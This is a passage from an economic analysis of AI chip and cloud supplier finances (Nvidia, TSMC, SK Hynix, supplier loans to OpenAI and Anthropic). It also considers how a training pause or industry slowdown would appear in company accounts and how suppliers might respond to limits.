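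| Growth in use | About 2-fold a year | Nearly 17-fold a year in tokens on AWS's Bedrock |
| Main buyers | Many indebted new companies | Mostly profitable cloud companies, plus some indebted ones |
| Largest supplier's support for customers | About a quarter of Lucent's yearly sales | Up to half of Nvidia's yearly sales |
| Life of the equipment | Decades for fibre | Perhaps three to seven years for chips |

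Nvidia's support for its customers looks worse than Lucent's, but Nvidia's profits would let it absorb losses far more easily. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of other companies' data-centre costs, and Tunguz (2026) puts its shareholdings in AI startups and smaller cloud companies at $101 billion. Together these equal about half of its expected revenue for the year. However, the shareholdings figure includes past gains in value, and most of the guarantees won't take effect for more than a year.

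A more important difference is that existing chips are heavily used. Telecom companies had built for traffic that never came, whereas AI companies can't get enough capacity for the customers they already have. That could change if a lot of new capacity arrives just as efficiency improves. Better algorithms could multiply the capacity of existing chips, as happened with cable already laid in the 1990s when engineers learned to send many signals down a single fibre.

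Internet traffic kept growing quickly after the dot-com crash, even as equipment sales collapsed. If Nvidia's sales fell by 30% in a quarter, that would be strong evidence that its customers had ordered too much, but much weaker evidence that AI development had slowed.

### How supplier profits add capacity

Suppliers' earnings also affect how fast developers can progress, most directly by paying for more production. A memory maker with an 80% margin can afford a new factory, which eventually lets developers train larger models.

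TSMC spends about 30% of its revenue on plant and equipment, so much of its profit becomes capacity. Nvidia owns no chip factories, but its profits mean memory makers can trust its promises to buy years in advance. Its $279 billion of supply commitments give them a reason to expand. This probably helped Nvidia raise its growth forecast, since it credited its suppliers as well as demand.

A lot of supplier profit is not spent on building factories. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, or 43% of its net profit. High prices in the power sector have brought very little new supply so far.

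SK Hynix has effectively sold its capacity until 2029, so factories that memory makers pay for with this year's profits may not help developers for several years. Nobody has measured how much less memory makers would have built with margins of 50% instead of 80%. They might have built nearly as much, because banks and customers would also have financed factories with guaranteed buyers.

### How supplier prices slow research

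But higher prices slow AI development, because a developer with a fixed budget can buy less compute. Tadepalli's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If compute costs 40% more and the research budget and staff stay the same, the developer gets 29% less research compute. Raising the remaining 71% to the power 0.45 gives 0.86, so software progress would be about 14% slower.

If Anthropic paid a 40% premium on its short-term deals in the third quarter, the premium raised its total compute bill by about 17%. On a fixed budget, that would slow progress by about 7%.

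But Anthropic let its budget rise and accepted an operating loss, so the higher prices may not have slowed its research. A developer with less cash would have had to cut back.

For the industry as a whole, the effect also depends on whether suppliers could have made more chips. When factories are already running at full capacity, a higher price changes only who gets the chips, not how many are made. It slows frontier development if the chips go to advertising or online shopping, and speeds it up if frontier developers outbid other buyers.

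Prices could matter more next year. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its next financial year. Its customers had benefited from its restraint on prices and could now lose some of that benefit.

### How supplier finance lets developers spend early

A developer can train a larger model this year if someone lends it money against next year's revenue. Suppliers are unusually willing to lend, because the developer spends part of the money buying from them.

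Nvidia's deal in Ohio is the largest example. SB Energy is building a campus there that will lease Nvidia systems to OpenAI for 20 years. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the cost of the land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. Nvidia has an excellent credit rating and will cover part of the loss if OpenAI stops paying, so banks are more willing to lend to SB Energy.

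Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from about 1.5 million GPUs. The wording is unclear about whether this covers 4.25 gigawatts or the roughly 8 gigawatts the site could eventually reach. The 4.25-gigawatt reading fits better because it implies $35 to $47 of revenue per watt, a range that includes the $38.10 Nishball and colleagues estimate for Vera Rubin systems. At 8 gigawatts, the revenue would be only $19 to $25 per watt.

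At a 75% gross margin, one generation of chips would earn Nvidia $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, enough to cover the guarantee. But if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, demand for chips would probably be falling too. Nvidia would then owe money on the guarantee just as it lost the sales that justified it. Lucent had a similar problem with its borrowers.

Anthropic has also arranged supplier finance. Forlini lists up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total of $77 billion is more than all the payments due in the coming year. However, Anthropic had about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, so it could have paid for next year's compute without this help. Supplier finance is more likely to have sped up OpenAI, which has been spending more on compute than it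 earns from customers. But the Ohio deal can't affect models until the first data centres open, which Nvidia expects in the financial year ending in January 2029.

Longer payment terms are a smaller kind of loan. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45 in the previous one. At Nvidia's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit. Tunguz links the increase to financially weaker buyers, but Nvidia attributes it to large agreements with customers with good credit ratings. If Nvidia is right, most of this credit went to companies that could have borrowed elsewhere, so it probably did little to speed up development.

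### When falling shares cut off the money

Supplier finance can also disappear quickly. A cloud company whose share price has halved raises less money by selling new shares, and lenders may charge it higher interest or refuse to lend. Developers that planned to rent its new data centres would have to wait.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its partners lose access to finance, the capacity it has ordered could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Some of its contracts explicitly depend on that access. Cape Fear Advisors found that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease for its site.

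On 25 October, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that rely on AI data centres for their revenue. CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, which is consistent with his claim. But Musk's company SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so it benefits if Anthropic doubts that smaller suppliers can deliver.

Nvidia's shares fell in November, leaving them down almost half since October, but so far there is little sign that this has cut off finance. Moody's lowered its outlook for Nvidia's credit rating from positive to stable but left the rating at Aa1, its second-highest grade. Nvidia pays for most of its commitments from sales rather than by issuing shares, so its guarantees depend more on its profits than on its share price. In the same week, investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares.

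Small cloud providers are most at risk, and their accounts for the period won't appear until early 2027. Even if they build less, it will be hard to show that falling share prices were the cause, because investors may have sold the shares when they already expected these companies to have trouble borrowing.

### If developers stopped training but kept selling

A pause in training might not show up in supplier revenue for a long time. None of Anthropic's minimum payments depend on what it uses the chips for, and those to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone total about $34 billion a year on average. If Anthropic stopped training new models tomorrow and kept selling the ones it has, the three companies would report the same revenue from those minimums.

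Anthropic would need time to find a use for the chips. Serving customers takes up to a third of its compute, so that work would have to triple to fill the rest. The cost of serving customers rose 135% in the year to June 2026, according to Kahn. At that rate, tripling would take about 15 months, or longer if new capacity kept arriving. Anthropic could fill the chips sooner by cutting prices or lifting customers' usage limits.

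New orders would fall before payments did. Anthropic has begun to lease buildings first and commit to chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. Delaying chip orders while keeping the leases would be an early sign of caution, though not necessarily about training.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are the easiest to drop because they need only 90 days' notice. They would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX reported $5.0 billion of third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. A sharp fall in that figure would be obvious, but it would be hard to interpret because Anthropic already plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

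A pause would be easier to detect with several kinds of data:

| Data | What a pause in training would do | Where outsiders can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier revenue | Perhaps nothing for a year or more | Quarterly accounts |
| Share of a developer's compute that serves customers | Raise it sharply | Roughly, in Anthropic's accounts |
| Rental prices for chips | Lower them, if several developers paused | Price indexes |
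| Largest training runs | Stop new records | Epoch AI's estimates, often months late |
| Capability scores | Flatten them once models already in progress come out | Epoch AI's index |

The most useful figure is the share of compute that serves customers. If Anthropic spent $3.3 billion of a $10 billion compute bill on serving customers, then moved half of the remaining compute to them, the share would double from 33% to 67% while the bill stayed the same. A very popular product could also cause such a rise. A doubling within one or two quarters, together with an unusually long gap between models, would be much harder to explain without a pause.

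If Anthropic used the chips freed by its six-week delay to pretraining its next model to serve customers, its fourth-quarter accounts should show a larger share of compute serving customers and no fall in the total compute bill. The effect of a six-week delay may be too small to distinguish from normal changes, though, and Anthropic could have used the chips for other research instead. In September, Anthropic proposed that developers regularly report how they divide their compute, which would show such shifts directly. Outside evaluators would still need to check the reports, because a developer that had broken a promise to slow down would have a reason to misreport.

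### What suppliers stand to lose from limits

Suppliers' contracts affect how much they would lose if governments or developers agreed to slow AI development. Cloud providers with guaranteed minimum payments would lose little at first. Nvidia has less protection, because it has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of components. If its sales fell, it would still have to pay for them, as Cisco did in 2001. If the slowdown also left OpenAI unable to pay its rent, Nvidia could owe money under its Ohio guarantee.

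Nvidia has opposed limits on its sales. In January 2025, it called the Biden administration's planned worldwide controls on AI chips "misguided", and in August it argued against requiring kill switches in chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, publicly rejected much of what Amodei had said about the dangers of AI.

Other suppliers have supported some restrictions. In 2023, Microsoft proposed that governments license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. In 2025, it backed a bill in Congress that would have made chipmakers offer AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon reportedly supported the bill too, which was in both companies' interests because they wanted more chips. Nvidia opposed it because it wanted more customers.

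This is only indirect evidence about how suppliers would respond to a slowdown. Export rules change who can buy chips, and a licence doesn't necessarily slow development. Microsoft also made its licensing proposal before it was spending $45 billion a quarter on capital projects, and might support it less now.

Developers have their own reasons to resist slowing down. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to slow down only with the rest of the industry. If it slowed down alone, it would have to keep paying for compute while its competitors released better models.

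The design of a limit would therefore affect who opposed it. A cap on the total number of chips would cut Nvidia's sales directly. A limit on training alone would let developers keep renting chips to serve their customers, so suppliers would have less reason to oppose it. But it would be harder to enforce using suppliers' accounts, because a developer could pay them the same amount whether or not it obeyed the limit.
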